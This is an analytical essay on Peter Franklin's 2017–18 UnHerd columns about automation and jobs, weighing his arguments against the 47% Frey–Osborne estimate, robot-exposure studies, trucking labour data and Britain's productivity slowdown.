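# Peter Franklin's UnHerd columns on automation, robots and the future of work

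## Peter Franklin, UnHerd and the job-loss forecasts of the 2010s

Peter Franklin is associate editor of UnHerd, a British opinion site. According to UnHerd, he was previously a policy adviser and speechwriter on environmental and social issues. From October 2017 he wrote a series of columns for the site on automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do. He asked whether robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy jobs, whose jobs would go first and what the political consequences would be. He was mostly pessimistic, and wrote in November 2017 that automation might well destroy most jobs over the long term.

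### The columns

Most of the pieces from 2017 and 2018 are short commentaries in which Franklin quotes somebody else's essay or reporting at length and puts his own remarks between the quotations. In his 24 November column (UnHerd, 2017), for instance, he challenges a *Wired* essay by the journalist James Surowiecki, who thought the fear of robots was overdone. Nearly all the statistics are Surowiecki's, including the claim that automation had made only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census obsolete by 2010 (elevator operator). Franklin replies that nobody can guarantee the safety of the other 270.

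The column that UnHerd (2017) ran on 8 November likewise takes its material from another writer's work, a *New Yorker* report by Sheelah Kolhatkar on a factory that was automating its operations. Its most memorable phrase, "meat robots", a name for workers who assist machines, also comes from the report. Franklin himself infers that employers have most to gain from automating well-paid jobs. Anyone judging his record has to separate his conclusions from the material he borrows, since a wrong number in a column may be another writer's mistake. Franklin is responsible for his conclusions and his choice of articles, and he admitted in the Surowiecki column that he had so far featured predictions from the scarier end of the range.

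UnHerd files the columns under the tag "Automation", together with pieces by other contributors such as Michael Burleigh and Graeme Archer. The ones that bear on work are these, all under Franklin's byline, with the longest titles cut:

| Date | Column |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2017 | In the future we won't have to work… |
| 8 November 2017 | Robots are coming for our low-skilled jobs… |
| 17 November 2017 | The full effects of automation will be way more disruptive than globalisation |
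| 24 November 2017 | The argument that robots won't take our jobs isn't all that reassuring |
| 13 December 2017 | What you need to learn about machine learning |
| 14 December 2017 | Does capitalism have an answer to 'fully automated luxury communism'? |
| 19 December 2017 | How to save your career from the march of the robots |
| 20 February 2018 | Trump, truckers and the automation paradox… |
| 28 February 2018 | Accelerationism, Blue Labour and the future of work |
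| 9 March 2018 | Advanced economies shouldn't depend on cheap labour |
| 15 March 2018 | The post-work society is already here |
| 1 May 2018 | Blue Labour versus the Accelerationists: Round Two |

In the same months UnHerd also carried Franklin's columns on driverless cars and online retail, which touch on employment only in passing.

### An old worry and its vocabulary

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of technological unemployment, which arises when machines remove the need for labour faster than people find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary, and expected a 15-hour working week by 2030. Later economists distinguished two effects of a new machine. It substitutes for workers when it does their tasks, and complements them when it makes their remaining work more valuable. Daniel Susskind, an economist whose book *A World Without Work* UnHerd later reviewed, accepts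 that the complementing effect has so far outweighed the substituting effect, but doubts that this will last.

Automation also affects employment through prices. Cheaper production lowers prices, households spend what they save on other things, and the firms that supply those things hire more staff. Haldane (2015) called this effect compensation in *Labour's share*, a speech he gave to British trade unionists as chief economist of the Bank of England. Franklin accepted this, and in the Surowiecki column he used it to explain why automation had not yet produced mass unemployment.

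History mostly supports the optimists. On Haldane's figures, British labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown by about 1.1% a year since 1750 and real wages by 0.9%, while around half the population was in work, much as in the early 19th century. He noticed that the debate tended to intensify when unemployment rose, as in the 1930s and 1980s, and to subside when it fell. In the 2010s, however, the debate revived because computers had begun to take on mental tasks as well as manual ones, and it was at least possible that workers would run out of other kinds of work to move into.

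### Where the 47% came from

Much of the argument in those years went back to a single, often repeated estimate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", by which they meant automation by computer-controlled equipment.

They began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves, and matched it to employment and wage data for 702 occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of these by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

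Frey and Osborne needed a way to compare occupations so that they could extend their 70 labels to all 702. They expected that handling objects in awkward or cluttered surroundings, inventing things and dealing with other people would stay hard to automate for a decade or two. They used nine O\*NET scores, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, to measure how much of this work an occupation demands. They then fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to the 70 examples to estimate how the labels varied with the nine scores. The model gives each occupation a number *f*, which the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts to a probability. An *f* of zero gives 50%, and a large positive *f* gives close to 100%.

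Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This good result means that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine scores. The test could not show whether the experts were right about the technology, because it checked the model only against their own labels. Frey and Osborne conceded that the true label becomes known only once somebody has computerised the occupation.

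The last step was to class occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk and those below 30% as low risk. This put 47% of employment in the high group, or some 65 million of the roughly 138 million jobs in the data, with 19% in the middle group and 33% in the low one. The high group included most transport, logistics and office support workers, along with cashiers and telemarketers. Managers, teachers and engineers were mostly in the low group. Risk fell as pay and education rose, an ordering that Franklin disputed in his column of 8 November.

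The 47% therefore measures technical feasibility. Frey and Osborne gave no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two" and stated that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They left out regulation, public resistance, wages and the price of equipment, although a firm with cheap staff has little reason to buy a robot. Because they used the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, they also did not count new occupations or growth in old ones, which could offset the losses. A forecast of net unemployment would need to include all these factors.

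Readers of popular accounts could easily miss these limits. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* explains the findings fairly and in plain language, but omits the warnings about cost, regulation and public resistance.

### Fifteen million British jobs

In his 2015 speech, Haldane reported that up to 15 million UK jobs could be at risk. Bank of England staff had reached this figure by applying the same kind of probabilities to UK employment. The unemployment figures in the speech imply a workforce of about 34 million, so 15 million was close to half of everyone in work.

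However, the 15 million was calculated differently from the 47%. Frey and Osborne counted every job in occupations with a probability above 70% and none in the rest. The Bank multiplied each occupation's probability by the number of people in it and added up the results. If two occupations employ 100 people each and have probabilities of 80% and 60%, the first method gives 100 jobs at risk and the second gives 140. Haldane's equivalent for the US was 80 million jobs, well above the figure of about 65 million in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, and part of the gap must come from the difference in method.

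He was fairly careful with the result, calling it a "broad brush estimate" and allowing that all such projections might prove far too pessimistic, as earlier ones had. *Labour’s Share* (2015), the Bank of England's press notice for the speech, refers to "many millions" of jobs over the next several decades and does not mention the 15 million.

### Tasks or whole jobs

Both estimates treat an occupation as something that machines either can or cannot take over. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane began an influential line of economic research that starts from tasks instead. For example, the economics writer Tim Harford (2020) says in *Book of the Week 1* that a machine is far more likely to take over adding up prices at a checkout than to replace the checkout assistant completely.

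Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, recalculated the 47% figure on this basis. They used an international survey in which individual workers report what they do at work, so two bookkeepers with different duties can receive different scores. First they attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers in the survey. Because each of the survey's occupation codes covers several of the 702 occupations, they gave every worker all the candidate probabilities, then repeatedly adjusted the weights towards the candidates that best fitted the worker's tasks and other characteristics. They used the resulting equation, which relates automatability to tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, to score workers in 21 countries.

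At the same 70% threshold, the share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Across the 21 countries, the share also averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Two occupations help to explain the drop. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks could do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. They had given retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% could do their work without either.

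Arntz and her colleagues used Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which rest on the 70 hand labels, rather than new judgments from experts who thought computers less capable. Nearly all of the difference between "almost half" and "fewer than one in ten" therefore comes from their decision to look at what individual workers do.

That ought to lower confidence in the 47%, but the other 91% of workers are not necessarily safe. In the task-based results, fewer scores are near the extremes, and workers outside the high-risk group include those at 65% as well as those at 5%. Franklin raised a related difficulty in the Surowiecki column. He granted that technology had so far automated tasks without eliminating most occupations, but partial automation can still reduce the number of people an occupation needs. His example was a Tesla truck that could travel in convoy with a driver only in the lead vehicle.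 Truck driving would still be an occupation, but most of the convoy's drivers would not be needed.

Arntz and colleagues answer this by pointing to how economies have usually adjusted, though that doesn't guarantee they will do so again. Firms adopt new machines slowly, workers move to other tasks when the machines arrive, and the new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and that workers with few qualifications would bear most of the burden of adjusting.

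### The record by 2022

Nine years after the Oxford paper, the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank that studies living standards, and the London School of Economics (LSE) compared the forecasts with what had happened in Britain. The Resolution Foundation's *Technology has not been the swift ‘job destroying tsunami’ many predicted* gives the main result in its title. The UK's working-age employment rate rose every year from 2013 until the pandemic and reached 76.3% in early 2020. In the four decades to the 2000s, its peaks had been around 73%. Some supposedly doomed occupations had boomed: between 2013 and 2019 the number of car washers grew by 38% and of kitchen assistants by 18%. (The Foundation credits the 2013 paper with a warning that 35% of UK jobs were at risk, but Frey and Osborne's estimates there cover only the US.)

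The forecasters were more accurate about which jobs were exposed. Costa and Yu, writing about the same research, found that low-risk occupations such as doctors and teachers had generally grown faster than high-risk ones such as shelf fillers. Over 40 years, employment in the jobs most exposed to robots fell by roughly half on average, and their wages grew by 10 percentage points less than wages in the least exposed jobs. So machines had been displacing people while total employment rose.

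It is less clear how reassuring the British total is, because British firms had bought so few robots. In 2019 Britain had 0.66 robots per thousand workers, while Spain, which had been at about the same level as Britain in 1993, had 3.07. British productivity had also stagnated, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of automation of any kind. High employment in such an economy is good evidence that firms do not automate a job merely because they could, but much weaker evidence about what happens to workers when firms do automate. The researchers thought it too early to judge the effects of AI in particular.

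## Why skilled jobs might go first: the columns of late 2017

In his column of 8 November 2017, Franklin argued that automation would start with better jobs. The common belief was that it would start with low-skilled, routine work, because the simplest tasks are the easiest to give to a machine. Franklin based his argument on cost, which must partly determine which jobs go if firms do not automate a job merely because they can.

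### The argument from cost

Franklin grants that machines can usually take over unskilled work more easily than skilled work. But unskilled workers are paid little, so an employer gains little by replacing them with machines. Replacing skilled workers, who are paid more, saves more money. Franklin therefore concludes that, among the jobs robots can do at any given time, "one should expect the best jobs to go first", leaving people to fight over the rest.

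Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine costs £30,000 a year to own and run and could replace either of two factory workers, a packer earning £20,000 or a technician earning £45,000. Replacing the packer would cost the firm an extra £10,000 a year, while replacing the technician would save it £15,000, so the firm replaces the technician. If the machine's cost later falls to £15,000 a year, replacing the packer would also save money, but only £5,000 a year.

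The example assumes that one machine, at one price, can do both jobs. Suppose a packing machine costs £15,000 a year and a machine that can do the technician's work costs £50,000, because it needs better sensors and more programming. The firm would save £5,000 by replacing the packer and lose £5,000 by replacing the technician, so the less skilled job would go first, as most people expected. The skilled job offers the bigger saving only if the more capable machine's extra cost is smaller than the gap in pay (here £25,000). Franklin compares only jobs that robots can already do, but two such jobs may need very different equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) report in *Robots and Jobs* that about two-thirds of the cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain the robots, and their bill presumably depends on how complicated the job is.

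The number of people in an occupation also matters, because suppliers can spread the cost of developing a machine over everyone it replaces. Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* gives the example of the United States' nearly 3.5 million cashiers and of AmazonGo shops, which had no checkout lanes. A small saving on each of several million cashiers could pay for more engineering than a large saving on each worker in a rare profession.

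Evidence in Franklin's own column also casts doubt on his first premise. He quotes the journalist Sheelah Kolhatkar, who observed that even in highly automated factories people still packed boxes and fitted tiny parts together. The most agile robot could pick up an unfamiliar object only 90% of the time, and a factory cannot tolerate one failure in ten. Franklin expected engineers to solve this, after which the "dark factory", which needs no lighting because nobody works in it, would become normal. Until they do, the difficulty helps his conclusion, because it protects some low-paid work that would otherwise be protected only by its low wages.

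### The furniture factory

Franklin took his main example from the same report, The New Yorker's *Welcoming Our New Robot Overlords* (2017). It describes a metal plant in Grand Rapids, Michigan, owned by Steelcase, the world's largest office furniture manufacturer. Workers there used to assemble tables by following a long list of steps and picking the right bolts and pins from a cart. Steelcase then installed "vision tables", computerised workstations that prescribe each step. A light comes on above the next part, an overhead scanner follows the work, and the system blocks the next step until the worker has completed the current one correctly. Franklin concluded that machines now did the skilled part of the job and people had the most junior roles, as "meat robots".

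That is more than the passage he quotes can support. With the vision table, workers no longer had to remember the sequence or check the result, but they still did the assembly. The cost argument depends on Steelcase paying less for skill, and the passage doesn't show that it cut pay or hired less skilled staff.

In *Now It's Humans Assisting Robots*, Michel Baudin (2017), who writes about manufacturing, disputes the idea that such systems must lower skill. He points out that someone who repeats the same minute of work 400 times a shift soon does it quickly and accurately without thinking. Prompts are useful when a job takes 20 minutes or every unit is different. In his view, they let operators concentrate on product quality, much as an automatic camera lets a photographer concentrate on composition. A manager can hire cheaper people to follow the prompts, but will then have trouble when the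 process goes wrong.

David Stinson, a Steelcase employee since the 1980s, told the *New Yorker* that the technology was "a big aid" and did not take responsibility away from workers. But he was a zone leader in charge of about fifteen people, and those who had to follow the lights may have felt differently. Franklin's worry about the quality of work has a historical precedent. Susskind (2025) argued in a lecture at Gresham College that the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the early 19th century, were wrong to expect mass unemployment but had legitimate grievances, because machines made their jobs worse in several ways.

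### Whose jobs industrial robots took

Franklin relied on Kolhatkar's summary of an early version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's work for evidence that automation harms blue-collar workers. The two economists, at MIT and Boston University, studied industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or carry things without an operator. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the growth of robot use in each of 19 industries, weighted by the share of local people who had worked in that industry before the robots arrived. Exposure is therefore higher in a town with many car plants than in one with many hospitals.

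They then compared exposure with changes in employment and pay between 1990 and 2007. A simple comparison could mislead, because American firms in some industries might have bought robots in response to troubles that were destroying jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, which should reflect advances in the technology rather than American troubles.

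Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper, *Robots and Jobs*, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people employed by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The published version's national estimates, 0.2 points and 0.42%, are within those ranges, so the result Franklin used held up. The losses are larger within an affected local area, at 0.39 points and 0.77%, or about six workers per robot. The national loss is about 3.3 workers per robot, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. This national figure depends on a model of how local areas trade with one another, and the economists advise more caution about it than about the local estimate.

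The most exposed zones were not in unusual decline between 1970 and 1990, and the result holds when Detroit is excluded. But the car industry's share of local employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure, so some other shock to car towns during the study period could distort the estimates. Robots in other industries had similar effects, though. When the two economists extended the period to 2014, the employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger. They suggest that wages had continued to adjust and that some of the lost employment may have come back.

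The study's findings mostly count against Franklin's view of which jobs go first. Job losses were concentrated in routine manual occupations such as machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. Pay fell mainly in the bottom 35% of the wage distribution, though among workers without a college degree the fall extended much higher. People with master's degrees or doctorates did not gain, which surprised the economists, but they were not the main losers either. However, welders and machinists are skilled and usually earn more than shop or kitchen staff, which suggests a weaker version of Franklin's claim, in which robots take the better manual jobs before the worst ones.

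Comparisons between industries and countries support the weaker version. Mayer (2024), in *Robots and industrialization*, finds that robots do not yet suit low-wage, labour-intensive manufacturing, because robots that can do the work are not always profitable, and expects this protection to end as robots get cheaper. VoxEU's *Industrial robots and inclusive growth* also places most robot use in higher-skill industries. On computers more broadly, an interview in Acumen's *We have been here before* describes a loss of routine middle-income jobs since the early 1980s, especially in manufacturing. Graduates on average continued to do well, and waiters, receptionists and cashiers were largely unaffected. The jobs in the middle went first because they paid enough to be worth automating and were routine enough for a programmer to specify, whereas the best jobs paid enough but were not routine enough.

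Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, comes closer to Franklin's assumption of one machine at one price. A firm can use the same system to draft a contract or answer a customer's email, so the machine may cost little more for the well-paid job than for the badly paid one. Neither task involves handling physical objects. The skilled-first argument is therefore more plausible for office work than for factories, though Acemoglu and Restrepo's data cannot settle whether it is correct for offices, because they stop in 2014 and cover only industrial robots. A firm would still need a lawyer if somebody had to check the contract and answer for it. Skilled jobs would go first, as in Franklin's argument, only where the software does enough of the job for the employer to stop paying the salary.

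### Robots and imports

Franklin published *The full effects of automation will be way more disruptive than globalisation* on 17 November, according to UnHerd's *Automation* page. For the years up to 2007, the evidence on whether automation or globalisation was more disruptive differs by country. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that Chinese imports lowered the share of people employed by about one percentage point, roughly 2.5 times the effect of robots.

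Carl Frey, co-author of the 47% estimate, found the reverse for Britain. In a *New Statesman* interview, *Carl Benedikt Frey*, Dunn (2023) reports research by Frey and Chinchih Chen on 352 British areas between 1991 and 2007, which found that robots replaced roughly 32,000 jobs and Chinese imports roughly 21,000. Both effects were small in a national workforce of tens of millions, and at Frey's average of nine workers per robot, 32,000 jobs implies only about 3,600 robots. Frey expected automation to matter more in future because China's rise had already happened, a forecast much like the one in Franklin's title.

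The 8 November column has a weaker statistic on the same theme, again from Kolhatkar. By one measure, the average American manufacturing worker earned 9% less in 2015 than in 1973, while the economy grew by 200%. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the average worker's pay with the total output of a growing population. It also doesn't separate the effect of robots from that of trade or other causes.

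### Higher pay, unions and training

Franklin's cost argument left him pessimistic about both populist and centrist remedies. Populists wanted stronger unions, controls on migrant labour and import barriers. He doubted that these would raise wages, and thought that if they did, they would also give employers more reason to automate the jobs. He saw the same "Catch-22" in training, the centrist remedy. It would make people's jobs more vulnerable to automation unless it prepared them for work that robots couldn't do in the next couple of decades.

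Acemoglu and Restrepo's model includes a formula for the saving from a robot, which makes it possible to check this. In simplified notation, the proportion of cost saved is

s = 1 − R / (nW)

where R is the yearly cost of a robot, W is a worker's yearly pay and n is the number of workers whose output the robot matches. If s is negative, nobody buys the robot. For their calculations the economists assume that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%, which implies that it costs 2.1 times one worker's pay. The table starts from those ratios and uses invented wages, with the robot at £63,000 a year.

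| Case | Pay per worker | Workers one robot replaces | Wages saved | Saving after paying for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £30,000 | 3 | £90,000 | £27,000 (30%) |
| Pay rises 20%, output unchanged | £36,000 | 3 | £108,000 | £45,000 (42%) |
| Training raises pay and output 20% | £36,000 | 2.5 | £90,000 | £27,000 (30%) |
| Training raises output 20% and pay 10% | £33,000 | 2.5 | £82,500 | £19,500 (24%) |

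Franklin is right that a pay rise without an increase in output encourages automation, whatever policy produces it. He is wrong to treat training the same way. A better-trained worker does more, so a robot replaces fewer such workers, and the incentive to automate grows only if pay rises faster than output. If the employer keeps part of the gain, as in the last row, training makes the job safer. A steep enough fall in the price of robots would still outweigh any of these differences. Import barriers are more complicated than he allows, because a tariff can also increase demand for goods made at home, and so for the workers who remain in a partly automated factory.

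Franklin's treatment of unions has a different gap. He considers only whether the employer buys the machine, not what happens to the worker afterwards. In Dunn's interview, Frey says that where unions can protect employment, a company that installs a robot finds or creates another job for the person it displaces, and its productivity also rises. He contrasts the United States, where robots tend to remove jobs, with Germany, where they tend to create them. If Frey is right, higher labour costs may well encourage automation, as Franklin feared, without leading to dismissals.

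Frey's claim has limits, and he acknowledged some of them. "There's nothing magic about unions," he told Dunn, and he expected the benefits mainly where employers and unions trust each other. Sweden, with about 65% of workers in unions, had relatively few strikes, while Britain, with under 25%, had lost 1.6 million working days to industrial action in six months. Bargaining inside one company also doesn't help staff at its competitors. If warehouse robots help Amazon expand, its own workers may be content while people at the firms it drives out of business lose their jobs. Germany and the United States differ in many other ways, so the contrast between them is weak evidence that bargaining is the cause.

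### Cheap goods and slow growth

In his 24 November column, Franklin took on a harder objection, from James Surowiecki's *Wired* essay. According to the figures UnHerd reproduces, American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, by about 1.2% a year after 2007, and by only 0.6% in the two years before the essay, just as anxiety about robots increased. Surowiecki thought people feared two incompatible futures, a robot takeover and slow growth, since output would soar if robots took over industry after industry.

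Franklin replied that the two were compatible. When machines make something free or nearly free, it adds almost nothing to GDP, just as fresh air adds nothing. People also eventually want no more of it, as with food. Automation can keep making a country richer only if it increases the supply of whatever is still scarce.

This argument has some merit. An economy might have 200 workers, half producing food and half caring for the sick. New machines halve the labour that food requires, and since nobody wants more food, 50 workers move into care. The next halving frees only 25 workers, and the one after that about 12. Farming improves as fast as ever, but each round adds less to total output, so overall growth slows.

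But nobody in the example is unemployed. If the first 50 workers had stayed idle instead, 150 people would be producing what 200 produced before, and output per hour would be a third higher. Large job losses should therefore show up as rising productivity, as Surowiecki said, unless the free goods drop out of the statistics. Franklin doesn't estimate how much output has dropped out in this way. His reply shows how automation and slow growth can coexist, which is easier to explain than mass unemployment and slow growth together.

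### Choosing a skill that lasts

By 19 December Franklin was advising individuals to develop skills that will stay in demand but "can't, or won't, ever be automated", though he admitted that the difficulty is predicting which ones. The word "won't" allows for work that machines could do but that people prefer to keep for themselves. In November he had allowed the same exception for training, and here he applies it to one person's career.

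Franklin drew on a *Boston Globe* essay by Alan Wirzbicki about rescuing old technologies. One of its examples is 70-millimetre film, which Hollywood used from the 1950s for productions such as *Ben-Hur* and which enthusiasts kept in use after the move to digital projection. Wirzbicki thought that the most recently developed skills might be the most likely to disappear for good, because amateurs can keep a traditional craft going more easily than a complicated modern technology. This is awkward for anyone choosing a career, since a difficult, specialised and fairly new skill can still become obsolete.

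## Labour shortages, cheap labour and weak productivity: the columns of early 2018

In February 2018 Franklin wrote about an industry where automation seemed to be causing problems before it had replaced any workers. American trucking firms were complaining that they couldn't find enough drivers, and one suggested reason was that people expected driverless trucks to make the job obsolete.

### The trucker column

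Franklin's column of 20 February starts from a Bloomberg article by Conor Sen, who reported that employment in truck transportation had barely changed since mid-2015 and was no higher than at its previous peak in 2006. Sen blamed talk of self-driving trucks, arguing that few people will commit to the weeks of classes needed for a commercial licence to join an industry "that might be going away".

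Franklin turned Sen's explanation into a vicious circle. The push for automation discourages people from learning the skill, the resulting shortage raises costs, and firms then push harder for automation. He was sure that trucks would eventually need few drivers or none, and that the shortage would then cease to matter. Until then it might hold back productivity and push up interest rates. Worse, he thought, it would keep governments from noticing the next wave of automation, which would end "millions of jobs". He closed with a reminder that robots can't vote, addressed to Donald Trump, whose campaign had adopted the trucker's hat as its symbol.

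So far, the number of employed heavy-truck drivers in the United States has grown, from about 1.75 million in 2017 (Burks and Monaco, 2018, *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*) to almost two million in 2022 (Salman, 2025, *End of the Road?*). That five-year rise was roughly double the 108,400 that government statisticians had projected for the decade from 2016 to 2026. Franklin gave no date for his wave of job losses, so these figures can't refute it, but they show that fear of robots had not stopped the industry from recruiting.

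Complaints of a driver shortage also predate the technology. Burks and Monaco trace them to the late 1980s, and the industry's main association has pressed the point since 2005. The two economists found the usual signs of a tight labour market from 2003 onwards. Pay and employment held up well against other blue-collar jobs, and fewer drivers were unemployed. But people moved into and out of trucking in response to pay, much as they do in other occupations, and nothing in particular kept them out. By the industry's own account, the shortage was mostly in long-distance haulage of full loads for hire, which employs between a sixth and a quarter of heavy-truck drivers. Overdrive's *Federal report casts serious doubt on ‘driver shortage’*, a trade-press account of the same research, describes the difficulty as keeping drivers rather than finding people willing to drive. That seems plausible,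 since federal rules allow about 60 hours of work a week and don't require extra pay for overtime.

If drivers respond to pay, firms can end a shortage by paying more, a step Franklin leaves out of his circle. Higher pay would still strengthen the case for driverless trucks, as he had argued about wages in general the previous November. The circle can therefore continue without a lasting shortage, but the argument needs some evidence that fear of automation keeps people out of the job.

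### Whether drivers act on the fear

Salman, a researcher at the University of Washington, used the spread of Waymo's robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, to look for that evidence. They reached the public around Phoenix in 2017, San Francisco in 2021 and Los Angeles in 2024. Someone who sees a robotaxi every day may well conclude that trucks will be automated next.

In California he compared zip codes inside the robotaxi areas with others in the same county. After the cars arrived, the share of driving licences that covered tractor-trailers fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage points relative to the other zip codes, a large drop given the state average of about 2.8%. But Waymo chose where to operate, and truckers could have been leaving those neighbourhoods for some other reason.

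Salman therefore turned to New York State, which had no robotaxi service in his data. He measured each zip code's exposure as the share of its Facebook friendships that were with people in robotaxi areas, on the theory that news travels between friends. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the tractor-trailer share of new licences was 0.23 percentage points lower, or about 9% of the average. The difference was larger among drivers aged 42 and under, at 0.41 points, as one would expect because they have more working years to lose. Salman found no similar effect on licences for buses and smaller trucks, whose drivers do more besides driving. He also found none from friendships with comparable places that had no robotaxis.

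He extrapolates the main result to about 180,000 fewer drivers nationally, which is probably too many. His own check on national survey data gives an effect of only 1.2% of average employment in driving, or about 24,000 of two million drivers. That figure may be too low, because the survey covers a wider group of drivers and his sample ends in 2021. All these comparisons are between more and less exposed areas, so they don't show whether people in the less exposed areas took the vacant jobs. The growth in total employment suggests that many people somewhere did.

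Salman independently describes much the same loop as Franklin, in which workers avoid an occupation they think is doomed, labour costs rise, and firms have more reason to automate. He tested the first step and has some support for the second, since drivers in more exposed areas earned slightly more. His data cover only drivers and their households, so they don't show whether trucking firms automated any sooner.

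Franklin's sequence, with scarcity first and mass job losses later, has a precedent. *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Costas Cavounidis and three colleagues, describes what happened to teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons. Only about 10,000 motor trucks were registered in the US in 1910. Over the next ten years, the number of 30-year-olds entering the trade fell by about a third compared with the previous decade, while more older men joined, perhaps expecting to retire before the work disappeared. Between 1917 and 1919, teamsters' wages rose relative to those of similarly paid workers. The number of teamsters then fell from 350,657 in 1920 to 177,815 in 1930, and their wages fell sharply. The parallel is imperfect, though, because over a million trucks were on the road by 1920, so some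 of the young men who stayed away were reacting to competition that had already arrived, and because motor trucks still needed drivers.

Recent figures look a little like the start of that story. The NBER's charts show that truckers earned about 5% less in 2006 than people in the occupations they most often move to or from, and about 2% more by 2022. The number of truckers relative to workers in those occupations fell after 2016. A shortage of recruits would produce this pattern, but the pandemic might also have done so, and the researchers thought it was too soon to say which was responsible.

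Salman wrote in November 2025 that driverless trucks had still not been widely deployed. D'Agostino and Fuller (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking*, expect partial automation to spread faster than trucks with nobody on board, and think that driver-assistance systems could help firms keep their staff. That would work against Franklin's circle, because a safer and less tiring job should attract recruits. D'Agostino (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality*, concludes from interviews with 18 experts from industry, labour and government that people will have lasting roles in trucking. Neither finding guarantees the present number of jobs, because partial automation could also reduce it, as with the Tesla convoy that Franklin cites again here.

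### Cauliflowers and cheap labour

On 9 March Franklin wrote about a shortage of farm labour that he wanted machines to fill. British farms relied on migrants for manual work, which can account for around half of a farm's costs, and many people feared that Brexit would leave crops to rot. The column draws on a *Telegraph* report from a cauliflower field in Cornwall, where the University of Plymouth was testing a harvesting robot. The robot's jointed arm can be made stiff or soft to suit the task, and cameras and sensors in its hand assess which heads are ready to cut.

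"Obviously, the way forward is automation," Franklin wrote. He suggested paying for it with some of the billions that Britain would no longer distribute under the European Union's farm policy. He argued more broadly that cheap labour is never really cheap, because others besides the employer bear part of the burden. Taxpayers top up low wages through tax credits and housing benefit, local communities absorb rapid changes in population, and the workers' home countries lose people. He doubted that an economy dependent on such labour had "any right to call itself advanced".

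This argument is stronger than it may look, because it explains why a choice that makes sense for an employer might be bad for everyone else. A reply to similar worries in the *Wall Street Journal*, published on the American economics site Econlib, suggests that employers have a better incentive than economists to judge whether they will regret relying on migrants, because their own money is at stake. That may be true of employers' own costs, but Franklin is concerned with costs that fall on other people. He doesn't put figures on those costs, and he leaves out what migrants pay in tax and gain in wages, so he hasn't shown that there is a net loss.

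There is some evidence that plentiful labour delays farm machinery. LSE (2018) reported on its blog that agricultural technology had concentrated on cultivation and growing, mainly because farms had never been short of pickers. But the same article adds that strawberry picking is hard to mechanise. Breeders have spent generations making cereals uniform and easy to harvest, whereas strawberry pickers return to the same plants repeatedly and must tell ripe, unblemished fruit from green. A machine that could do this would take enormous investment. Brexit was not a clean test of Franklin's proposal, because growers could still recruit abroad. Vittles' *Soft Fruit and Hard Labour* describes a fruit business that has 650 workers and whose seasonal staff are nearly all migrants on short-term visas.

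In his November column, Franklin warned that if unions or migration controls raised wages, employers would have more reason to automate. In March he recommended automation as the cure for low wages. The economics is the same in both columns: robots become a better buy when labour gets more expensive or the state pays part of their cost. But in November he was thinking of workers who wanted to keep their jobs, and in March of hard seasonal work that few British people wanted. That distinction is reasonable for picking cauliflowers, but it doesn't cover all low-paid work. Many British people wash dishes or stack shelves and would rather do that than have no job, and a policy of making cheap labour scarce would put their jobs at risk of the automation he warned about in November.

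### Why weak productivity is awkward for forecasts of job loss

The March column is about costs and who bears them, but it never mentions national productivity. Franklin had linked cheap labour to productivity earlier, in a column of 18 September 2017 which UnHerd lists as *How cheap labour undermines economic productivity*. The background is Britain's productivity puzzle, the unexplained slow growth in output per hour since the 2008 financial crisis.

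*‘The rise of the robots’ and ‘productivity pessimism’ can’t both be right* (Corlett, 2017) gives the productivity figures from around the time Franklin was writing. Output per hour had grown by 2.3% a year over the three decades before 2008, but by only 0.1% a year in the decade after. Ten years at the old rate would have raised it by about 25%, but it rose by about 1%, so British workers were producing roughly a fifth less per hour than the old trend implied. The government's independent forecasters had stopped waiting for a recovery and now expected growth of no more than 1.2% a year.

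James Surowiecki had already pointed out the American version of this difficulty to Franklin: if robots are replacing a country's workers, its productivity should be soaring. In Britain, the Bank of England's estimate put 15 million jobs at risk, out of about 34 million. If those jobs disappeared over 20 years and total output stayed the same, 19 million people would be producing what 34 million had, so output per worker would rise by 79%, or about 3% a year. That is well over twice the official forecast, before counting any ordinary improvement. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the jobs most at risk tend to be low-paid ones that add less to output, but it could hardly be 0.1%.

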